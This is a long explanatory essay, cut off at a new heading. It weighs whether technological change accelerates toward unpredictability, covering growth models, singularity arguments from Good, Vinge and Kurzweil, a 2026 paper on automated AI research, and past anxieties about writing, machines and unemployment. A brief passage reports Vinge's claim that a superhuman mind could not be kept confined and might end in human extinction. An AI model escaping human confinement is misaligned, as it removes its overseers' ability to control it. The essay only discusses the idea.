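# Does technological change accelerate beyond prediction, or does each age only think so?

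## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Technological change is the process by which people invent tools and methods, improve them and spread them. Scholars measure it in many ways, including patents, output per worker and transistors per chip. They have disagreed for more than a century about where it is heading. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has intensified the disagreement, because AI can do part of the work of inventing new technology.

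One claim is that technology improves faster and faster, and that at some point nobody will be able to predict what comes next. People who make this claim usually expect machines that design better machines to bring that point about. Another claim is that each major technology brings a "moment of doubt", a period when many informed people question whether some human ability, role or power of foresight will survive it, and that so far the doubt has passed. If these moments recur regularly, doubt in the 2020s is weak evidence of anything new.

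One claim is about the rate of technological change, and the other is about how people respond to it. Past false alarms affect how much we should trust the next one, but only measuring the rate of change can show whether it is accelerating. Both claims could be true if people worried needlessly about earlier machines while change was accelerating towards something they could not foresee. Both could also be false if change is slowing down and the present doubt has no precedent.

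Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The history of technological anxiety and the future of economic growth*, describe technology as a source of cultural anxiety throughout history. The opposite fear, that innovation will run out, also recurs. They recount that during the Great Depression the economist Alvin Hansen feared that innovation was exhausted and growth was over. It is unclear how much this record proves. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, include past alarms among their five objections to an economic model in which AI erodes shared human knowledge, but they still consider the model's central harm credible.

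*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes about the future of AI rest more on philosophical disagreements about history than on technical ones. This is partly right, but people can measure the shape of past growth once they agree on what the words mean.

### Kinds of growth

In everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". In mathematics it is the name of one particular pattern.

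Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time never changes. In super-exponential growth the percentage keeps rising, so the doubling time shrinks. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that follows a curve such as C/(T − t), where t is the time, T a fixed date and C a constant. As t approaches T, the divisor approaches zero and the value goes to infinity. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1.

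| Year | Linear: adds 1 each decade | Exponential: doubles each decade | Super-exponential: multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on | Hyperbolic: 50/(50 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 50 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |

For thirty years the hyperbola is the lowest of the four, and in year 40 it only equals the straight line. It reaches 50 in year 49 and passes 500 about a month before year 50. Its first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and so on without end, and together these intervals add up to exactly 50 years. The super-exponential column also speeds up, but it has a finite value in every year, however distant.

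People often confuse those two patterns. Ord (2026) gives an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. This growth is faster than exponential, but the measure would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued forever.

A single equation covers the other three columns:

dA/dt = k A^r

Here A is the level of technology on some measure, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly the current level affects further progress. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r.

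- **r below 1.** Doubling A less than doubles the speed, so percentage growth falls as A rises. An r of 0 gives a straight line, and an r of ½ gives growth with the square of time. Below 0 even the absolute speed falls. There is no ceiling in any of these cases.
- **r equal to 1.** Speed rises in step with the level, and growth is exponential.
- **r above 1.** Doubling A more than doubles the speed. Growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date. With r at 2 and k at 0.02, the equation gives the last column of the table.

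Small differences in r greatly change the date at which growth becomes infinite. For a technology that starts out growing at a rate of one doubling per decade, that date is about 14 years away if r is 2, about 144 years away if r is 1.1, and more than 14,000 years away if r is 1.001. Exponential growth, which many people treat as the normal case, occurs only when r is exactly 1.

Ord points out that the equation cannot describe growth like that in the super-exponential column, because A becomes infinite at a finite date whenever r is above 1. Other equations can describe such growth. For example, if the speed is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, A grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

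In work on automated research, r often has a different meaning. It stands for the returns ratio, which is the returns to research labour divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the returns ratio is 1.5, while the exponent in the equation above, for research that AI does alone on a fixed stock of computers, is 1 + 0.6 − 0.4, or 1.2. Although the two numbers differ, the ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is.

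A finite-time singularity is the date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a famous one for world population, which fell in November 2026. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the formula will stop fitting first. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, also accepts that the formula will stop fitting, and objects to economists who rule out such formulas on the grounds that infinite knowledge is impossible. A model can fit well for a long time and then fail, and the date by which it must fail may mark a change of regime.

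### The S-curve

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve, which starts exponentially, slows and approaches a ceiling. The usual form is the logistic curve:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, and the bracket is the fraction of it that A has not yet reached. When A is 1% of the ceiling, the bracket is 0.99 and percentage growth is 1% below the exponential rate. When A reaches half the ceiling, percentage growth is half the exponential rate.

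The early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every decade without limit, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After 50 years they stand at 32 and 31, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After 100 years they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after 150 years at 32,768 and 970. The first 50 years also don't reveal where the ceiling is, because a ceiling of a million would fit them about equally well.

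Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves to many trends, applied one to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at around 72%, though he offered the figure as notional. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, use in the United States was around 92% and still rising. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a long-standing opponent of Modis, accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but holds that a new, steeper one takes over as the old one flattens, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Hyperbolic growth can flatten too, and according to Ord it could do so after fitting the data closely over a vast range of capability.

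All of these labels depend on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the standard rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A measure can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. When a system stops making mistakes, the average time between them becomes infinite, while its share of correct answers only reaches 100%.

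### Three things called "singularity"

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". People have since used "singularity" for many different ideas. Sandberg lists nine, of which three matter most.

The simplest claim is that each period brings more technological change than the one before, because existing technology helps people develop new technology. This claim does not depend on machines becoming smarter than people.

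An intelligence explosion, in current usage, is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems that design better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same. Whether such a loop could meet the conditions for a finite-time singularity is a separate question.

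The third is a limit to foresight. The computer scientist and novelist Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He placed the wall at the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people would have to discard their old models.

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that modest versions of these three ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. If change follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive, the future is not wholly unpredictable. If an intelligence explosion makes progress run at the speed of transistors, the old curves no longer hold. No one can consistently extend a chart of computing power to 2099 and also call the later twenty-first century unknowable.

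A technological singularity is a claimed point in history at which superhuman intelligence makes further change too fast or too strange to foresee. It does not require any quantity to become infinite. Sandberg notes that some critics have confused it with a mathematical singularity and dismissed it as unphysical because nothing can grow to infinity.

### Not knowing when, not knowing what, and not understanding

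"Unpredictable" can also mean several things. Seismologists can describe what a large earthquake will do to a city but cannot say when it will happen. An election has a known date but an uncertain result. Vinge's 1993 forecast was more like the election case. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he had almost nothing to say about what would follow.

Being unable to understand an outcome is a deeper kind of ignorance than being unable to predict it. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind, even running at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. People facing a far superior intelligence might be like the dog, able to watch the outcome happen but not understand it.

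Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess. To predict the exact moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person would have to play at its level. But a weak player can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win, and can often understand a move once a commentator explains it. Since someone can predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, a superior intelligence would not by itself make everything about the future unpredictable.

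Evidence of one kind of ignorance about a technology is not evidence of the others. A forecast can be wrong about the date by twenty years and still describe the invention correctly. Uncertainty about dates and designs is also ordinary. Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, treat unpredictable failures and unexpected successes as a general feature of innovation. A lasting inability to understand the result would be a much larger departure from past experience.

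### Paradigms, and technologies that break them

People who expect a break of that size often call it a paradigm shift. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, popularized the word "paradigm" in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He used it in two senses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a solved problem so impressive that researchers model their later work on it, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions. In the broad sense, it is everything a scientific community shares: theories, instruments, values and background assumptions.

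In Kuhn's account, while a paradigm holds, scientists solve familiar kinds of puzzle by familiar methods, and their solutions accumulate. If enough results resist explanation, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, and a revolution follows when a rival replaces it. Kuhn thought a revolution differed in kind from faster progress because it changed the standard by which scientists judge an answer. Many of Newton's contemporaries faulted his theory of gravity for letting bodies act on each other across empty space without a mechanism. Later physicists, trained on Newton, favoured Coulomb's law of electrical attraction partly because it resembled Newton's law. Kuhn called theories incommensurable when they share no common measure in this way. Scholars still dispute whether any historical episode fits the strict description, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific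 Revolutions* (2009).

Dosi and his co-authors apply a similar idea to engineering. A technological paradigm consists of a shared body of knowledge, ways of solving problems and a basic design. Engineers who work within it improve their products along a steady trajectory. For example, aircraft gain speed and range, and chips gain transistors. The main disruption to a trajectory is a radical change in the underlying knowledge. A paradigm-breaking technology therefore replaces both the knowledge and the measure of improvement, so nobody can describe its effect as further progress along the old trajectory.

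Technology can change quickly without a break in Kuhn's sense. Transistor counts, for example, grew exponentially for decades within one paradigm. Kurzweil uses "paradigm" more loosely, for any method that works until it is exhausted, and in that usage each shift to a new method keeps a single exponential curve going. A break in Kuhn's sense would leave no common scale on which to draw the curve. So a long, smooth chart of progress is evidence of fast change, and if anything it counts against a break in Kuhn's sense during the years it covers.

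### The three views

The acceleration view is that technological change keeps speeding up and will pass a point beyond which nobody can predict the future. Most of its supporters expect change to pass that point through AI systems that build better AI systems.

The recurrence view is that doubt about human abilities returns with each major technology and has so far passed. Its supporters conclude that such doubt today shows little about whether AI is different.

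The levelling-off view is that fast progress is one stretch of a curve that eventually flattens. Its supporters expect the flattening either because technology runs into physical and economic limits or because new ideas get harder to find.

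## The case that change accelerates until the future cannot be foreseen

The acceleration view is older than the computer. The American historian Henry Adams put numbers to it in 1904, when the most impressive machines he knew were steamships and dynamos. Later writers instead attributed the acceleration to machines that design machines, and most recently to AI systems that do the research on their own successors.

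### Henry Adams and the doubling of coal power

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams tried to measure social progress as a physicist measures motion. He chose as his measure the useful power the world got from coal. That power roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, about a 64-fold increase, partly because engines became three to four times better at turning coal into power. He checked the rate against the ocean steamer. In 1905 anyone could use 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean for a small sum. Halving the horsepower every ten years gives 234 for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

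Adams's coal figures are evidence of fast growth over sixty years, but a constant doubling time gives only exponential growth. To show that the percentage rate had risen, he needed slower growth in earlier centuries, so he proposed a doubling every 25 or 50 years, back to 1400. He had no data for this guess, and wrote that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He also suggested squaring the force of one century to get that of the next, and added that any other formula would do as well.

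Adams predicted that an American living in 2000 would control unlimited power and "think in complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind", and he concluded that a teacher in 1900 could not know what to teach such a person. The human mind had always managed to react to new forces, and Adams saw no proof that it would now fail, "but it would need to jump". He knew that John Stuart Mill's generation had looked forward to a stationary period after the burst of new power, but he thought the discovery of radium had refuted them by showing that nature's supply of force was inexhaustible.

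In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", a 1909 essay collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams used the law to calculate dates. He divided history into phases of thought and assumed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. His "Mechanical Phase" ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, which implies that the religious phase before it lasted 90,000 years. The "Electric Phase" after it would last about seventeen and a half years, to 1917. A final "Ethereal Phase", only some four years long, would end in 1921, when thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities". If the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, the same calculation would put that limit at about 2025.

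The result of this arithmetic depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counted in months the Electric Phase would have lasted five years and ended in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. Counted in centuries, it would last until 2073. Thought reaches its limit in 1921 only because Adams stopped counting there. Repeated square roots of 300 approach 1 but never fall below it, so every later phase would last more than a year and the series would never end.

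He also left open what would happen at the limit. It might be a long stationary period of the kind Mill expected, or a change as complete as that of water into steam. Critics have been unenthusiastic about the essay, and according to Shaddox, in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*, some of them think that Adams did not mean it seriously. Still, later writers have used the same method, putting the great transitions of history in order and extrapolating from the shrinking gaps between them.

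### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

Von Neumann's famous remark about "some essential singularity" is weak evidence of what he believed. It comes from *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Ulam (1958), who paraphrased the conversation in one sentence and did not date it. Ulam wrote that beyond the singularity "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue", but he mentioned no mechanism or timetable.

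Von Neumann's 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, suggests what he had in mind. He described a "rapidly maturing crisis", caused by an accelerating industrial revolution that was running out of geographical and political room on a planet of fixed size. That diagnosis does not depend on machines smarter than people, and Vinge also concluded that von Neumann was thinking of normal progress. According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once.

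*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of the idea of machines that improve machines. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Such a machine would by definition be a better designer than any person, but that alone does not guarantee an explosion. People must be able to build the first machine, the process must repeat (which Ord describes as implicit in Good's text), and the gains must not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine has a capability of 1, and successive redesigns add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Each machine is then better than the one that designed it, but none reaches 2. Much of the later debate is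 about whether the gains would shrink in this way.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date, because it concerns what would happen once such a machine existed. He believed that its designers would first have to learn more about the human brain or human thought, and he offered a theory of how the brain stores meaning. He was sure the project was worth the risk, and wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

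### Vinge's argument that foresight would fail

Vinge argued that Good's intelligence explosion would make the future beyond it unpredictable. According to Fisher and Severini, the first published statement that a technological singularity was inevitable appeared in a piece he wrote in 1983. In it, he argued that people could be more certain of the singularity than of the technical steps towards it, which he thought unpredictable and unimportant. Ten years later, he set out those steps in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

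Vinge's talk *The Singularity* (1993) begins with four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. But the first three, as he said, depend largely on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would hold back all three. He suspected that linking people more closely with machines would be easier than pure AI, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems.

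He expected progress to quicken after the event because it had quickened once before, when people began solving problems by thinking. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speeds would outpace people by a similar margin. They could also work on still more intelligent machines, and would finish them in less time. The comparison is persuasive for problems that a mind can solve by thinking. It is weaker where nobody knows enough to simulate the result, because even a fast thinker then has to wait for a real experiment.

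Vinge argued that prediction would fail once superhuman minds were driving events, because people's models of the future assume that humans are the most capable agents. He distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, and the extent of the failure would depend on which kind emerged. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind that runs faster. Outsiders might still understand its aims and methods, and would mainly have to adjust their timetable. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from a human one by more than speed, and Vinge's claim that the future cannot be foreseen depends on minds of this kind.

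Vinge still made some forecasts about life after the singularity, though he admitted that he had only analogies to go on, chiefly the rise of humans among the animals. He predicted that no one could keep a superhuman mind confined, and asked readers to imagine a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the keepers. The prisoner would have a year to think for about every half minute they had. He named human extinction as one possible outcome. He also expected that minds of roughly human ability would still find work as components of larger minds.

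Vinge expected superhuman machines to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He committed himself to fixed years because a fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such machines for thirty years, always some decades away. Vinge based his dates mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had accepted an estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of a human brain. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, so he thought superhuman machines would probably arrive only after the hardware had moved well past that point.

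Vinge also described what people should see as the singularity approached. Automation would replace higher and higher levels of work until the true technological unemployment that had long been predicted finally arrived. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. When he started writing in the 1960s, a new idea seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, although he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers who set it off.

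Vinge also said what would show that he was wrong, which is unusual for someone making such a forecast. Some participants in the workshop thought that a single neuron might compute far more than most people believed. If so, the machines of 1992 fell short of the brain by a factor of up to ten billion. Others put the gap at a factor of no more than a thousand. If computing power doubled every two years, engineers would close the smaller gap in about 20 years and the larger one in about 66. Vinge thought that there might never be a singularity if the larger figure was right, or if the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right. Hardware performance would instead begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. The result would look like a golden age and would also be "an end of progress".

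### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil has made the most ambitious attempt to turn the acceleration view into a general law. He has developed it since 1990 in talks and books, and the best known are *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its 2024 sequel. According to Fisher and Severini, he starts from the exponential improvement of microchips, as Vinge does, and generalizes it into his "cascade of S-curves", in which each technology builds on the ones before it.

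Kurzweil's exponential depends on new technologies continuing to arrive at regular intervals. Suppose that each new technology levels off at ten times the height of the one before, and that a new one arrives every 20 years. The total then rises tenfold every 20 years, doubling about every six years. If the gaps between arrivals grow longer, total growth is slower than exponential. If each gap is a tenth shorter than the last, infinitely many technologies arrive within 200 years and the curve reaches a finite-time singularity. The flattening of any single technology therefore does not refute Kurzweil, but past successions do not guarantee the next one.

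Kurzweil answers this worry by extending the law beyond technology. He sees a single process of increasing order that began soon after the Big Bang, and he plots the first chemical structures, living things, brains capable of abstract thought and human tools on one curve. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and puts the singularity, which he describes as a merger of human and artificial intelligence, in 2045. After that, he expects intelligence to spread out from Earth and fill the universe. In 2001 he called the singularity "our destiny", and several critics have accused him of arguing like a religious believer. Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book, thinks the same points show the middle of an S-curve.

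An exponential curve has no special point, so its shape gives no reason to choose 2045. To get a date, a forecaster has to choose a level of capability and find when the curve reaches it. In the example above, choosing a level ten times too low would make the forecast only 20 years early. An error in the growth rate is more serious because it builds up over the whole forecast.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil used "singularity" for a period of change so fast that it would seem to tear history in two. He did not expect a mathematical singularity and wrote that growth would become extreme but stay finite.

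Kurzweil and Vinge both believe in the singularity and extend hardware trends to predict when it will come, but they disagree about whether people can foresee what follows. Vinge thinks that such trends stop being a guide once superhuman minds exist. Kurzweil treats the singularity as a predictable stage in a process he already understands, and he extends his curve past it to describe what comes next. If he is right, change will become extraordinarily fast, but its general course will still be foreseeable. Of the two, only Vinge holds that change accelerates until the future cannot be foreseen.

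### Inevitable or only likely

People who hold these views also differ in how certain they are. Fisher and Severini call everyone who expects AI to transform society a "transformationalist", and divide the group into a strong camp, which thinks the change is inevitable, and a weak camp, which thinks it is likely. They place Vinge and Kurzweil in the strong camp and find the same certainty in more recent industry statements, such as a 2021 essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote of "Moore's Law for everything" and an "unstoppable" future.

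Fisher and Severini's main example of the weak camp is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2009 he wrote that a future beyond humanity as we know it requires present trends in technology to continue and superintelligence to be feasible. He thought both were probable but not certain. By Fisher and Severini's count, anyone who says that human-level AI is on the horizon needs three premises: intelligence is possible outside biology in a form that people can recognize, the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and technology keeps improving exponentially. The weak camp needs these to be probable, while the strong camp needs to be sure of all three. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all three together only a 51% chance.

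This list fits Kurzweil better than Good. Good's intelligence explosion requires that people can build a machine that is good enough at design, and that the returns from each round of improvement hold up, so someone could reject every long-run chart of progress and still accept his argument.

Vinge also does not fit the classification neatly. He added a motive to the technical argument. Every advance in automation, he argued, brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". This makes the singularity inevitable only if it is possible, and the same essay describes how it might never happen.

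Fisher and Severini suspect that the weak camp has borrowed more from the strong camp than it admits. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the same people who ran the polls, and people who answer questions about human-level AI are likely to take it seriously already. If the respondents got their opinions from Vinge and Kurzweil, the surveys add little independent support. Fisher and Severini also point out that belief can help bring the event about, because companies and governments that think a decisive technology is inevitable will race to build it first.

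### The case as it stood in September 2026

The strongest current statement of the acceleration view is more cautious than Vinge's or Kurzweil's and does not draw on cosmic history. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as economists, a philosopher and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. These companies gain when investors believe their products are this powerful, but the paper also calls for governments to inspect and constrain the companies' work, which makes it look less like promotion.

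The paper applies Good's argument to a research workforce instead of a single machine. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they act as a growing staff of researchers, which produces better AI systems and so grows further. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now. Better chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design chips, so this kind of feedback already exists, but the share of the work done without waiting for people would be new. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved system to develop the next one almost immediately, while new hardware needs years of construction and manufacturing.

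Where Good wrote "unquestionably", Chan and colleagues list four things that could stop the loop, and they call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

- **Diminishing returns.** Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The best available estimates suggest that a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to overcome this, but the data are limited, and in two of the three fields studied the margin of error also allows progress to fade.
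- **Computing power and data.** Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest AI systems, software alone cannot produce an explosion, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Data are a smaller problem in mathematics and programming, where a system can check its own attempts, than in biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** In one theoretical model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research gets past such tasks. No one has measured which tasks will resist or how much they will matter.
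- **Processes that take time.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, however capable its designers are. Companies can improve an existing model without repeating the whole process, but it is unclear how far that will take them.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to an explosion fits the existing evidence. They judge that the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level needed for one, though newer systems are probably getting close. In Fisher and Severini's terms, this is the weak version of the view, which makes it easier to defend. It also does not require infinite growth. Some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast, so growth must eventually slow, although nobody knows how much progress is possible first.

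The paper says less about foresight than Vinge did. Its main concern is that AI capabilities could grow faster than society can respond, which is a problem even if people can see roughly what is coming. It recommends precautions including emergency plans and war games, which make sense only if the broad types of danger are foreseeable.

Chan and colleagues are also unsure how far an explosion in AI would speed up everything else. They accept that even generally superhuman AI might not make technology as a whole advance much faster, because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would still need specialized materials, and both would have to comply with regulation.

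## The case that doubt about human abilities returns with each major technology

The recurrence view rests on what became of earlier warnings, made by careful, well-informed people, that technology was about to exceed human abilities. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, remarked that radio was only the latest invention to frighten parents, after films, cars, telephones and cheap paperbacks. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, quotes Gruenberg as an early witness to a pattern that has continued since.

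To support this view, its proponents need more than a list of scares. They need cases where the doubters had good reasons at the time, and they need to know how the doubt ended. In most of the famous cases, people doubted the future of human work, humans' place as the best at something, or their ability to foresee what was coming. The oldest case fits none of these categories well.

### Writing and printing

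In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and offers it to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that it will have the opposite effect. He says people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, and will read so much without being taught that they will seem wise when they are not. Socrates adds that a written text cannot answer questions.

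Plato's passage is genuine, but it is an odd example of alarm at a new technology, because Greeks had been using an alphabet for about four centuries when he wrote it. Phaedrus also immediately teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories. Thamus was probably right that readers would memorize less, although nobody measured it. He left out what people would gain from knowledge that no one has to memorize, such as long proofs and detailed accounts.

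The German abbot Johannes Trithemius defended copying by hand against printing in *In Praise of Scribes*, which he wrote in 1492, about forty years after Gutenberg's press began work. He argued that writing on parchment would last a thousand years, while a book printed on paper might last two hundred. He also valued copying as a discipline that kept monks from idleness and fixed scripture in their minds. He had his own book printed in 1494, and copies of that edition have lasted more than five hundred years. Copying by hand still dwindled as a trade. Trithemius was worried about a monastic discipline and the survival of texts, so his book is weak evidence of doubt about human abilities in general.

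### Human work

Of these doubts, the fear that machines will take people's work is the best documented. Historians can count jobs and wages, and the fear also led to riots, official inquiries and a body of economic theory.

The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, are the usual symbol of the fear of being replaced by machines. Mokyr and colleagues think later writers have greatly exaggerated how much these workers feared this. In Nottingham they were more concerned about low wages and working practices. In Lancashire the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a dispute with employers. The well-organized wool-croppers of Yorkshire clearly wanted to slow mechanization. The farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32 were protesting against cheap Irish labour as much as against the machines.

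Factories quickly displaced handloom weavers and frame knitters after 1815, and the real incomes of most home workers fell while factory wages rose. But mass unemployment did not follow, because the machines could do only a limited range of tasks and factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products created further trades, so a weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator. By many estimates, wages still took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the rise in productivity, so a weaver who feared the power loom in 1815 was right about his own prospects, though not about his grandchildren's.

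Economists of the time mostly expected displaced workers to find other jobs. In 1803 Jean-Baptiste Say argued that machines raise demand by lowering prices, and that people are needed to build and maintain them. Küsters and Schneider (2025) recount in *What is Technological Unemployment* that his British contemporary David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo publicly changed his mind in 1821.

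In a chapter added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, Ricardo argued that workers who thought machinery often harmed them were not merely prejudiced. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, who keeps £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, leaving a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before and takes his usual £2,000. That leaves only £5,500 for wages, and more than half of the jobs disappear. Since his profit is safe, he has no reason to avoid this.

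Ricardo's result depends on a sudden change, paid for with money that would otherwise have gone on wages. He admitted that inventions usually arrive gradually and are paid for from new savings instead. He expected cheaper goods to let owners save more and eventually hire again, and he warned that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad. Mokyr and colleagues say he was "terribly wrong" about the overall demand for labour. This is a little harsh, because Ricardo wrote that he only wanted to prove such harm was possible.

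By the late nineteenth century most economists had dropped the question. It returned as "technological unemployment", a term that the American economist Sumner Slichter probably coined in February 1928, when factory and railway jobs were disappearing. Slichter expected the problem to be permanent. Many writers credit the term to John Maynard Keynes, who used it in 1930, and Küsters and Schneider found that some of them also misread him. Keynes was describing his own time and called the problem "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He forecast that people a century later might work about fifteen hours a week. This was less fanciful than it now looks, because the working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and at that rate it would have reached 25.4 by 2015.

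The Depression made Slichter's view more popular. In 1935 the labour economist Ewan Clague predicted that machines would go on displacing workers faster than other jobs could absorb them. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that unemployment had little to do with machines. American unemployment fell from about a quarter of the workforce in 1933 to under 2% in 1944, even though factory machines had improved. The fall supports Lonigan, but a war economy with millions of people in uniform is an unusual test.

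The fear came back with the computer. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of academics, writers and activists, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. Their three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", by which they meant combining computers with self-regulating machines. They expected cybernation to make output almost unlimited while needing less and less human labour. Since most people got their income from work, the committee called for a guaranteed income as a right.

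These fears had some basis, because unemployment had averaged 6.7% in 1961 and was still above 5%. A national commission on automation, which Johnson set up later in 1964, reported in 1966 that weak demand had been the main reason for high unemployment. By then a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War had raised demand, and unemployment was below 4%. This fall in unemployment as demand rose is hard to reconcile with the committee's claim that the link between production and jobs was already breaking. It is weaker evidence about what computers would do once they could do most kinds of office work.

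### Human rank

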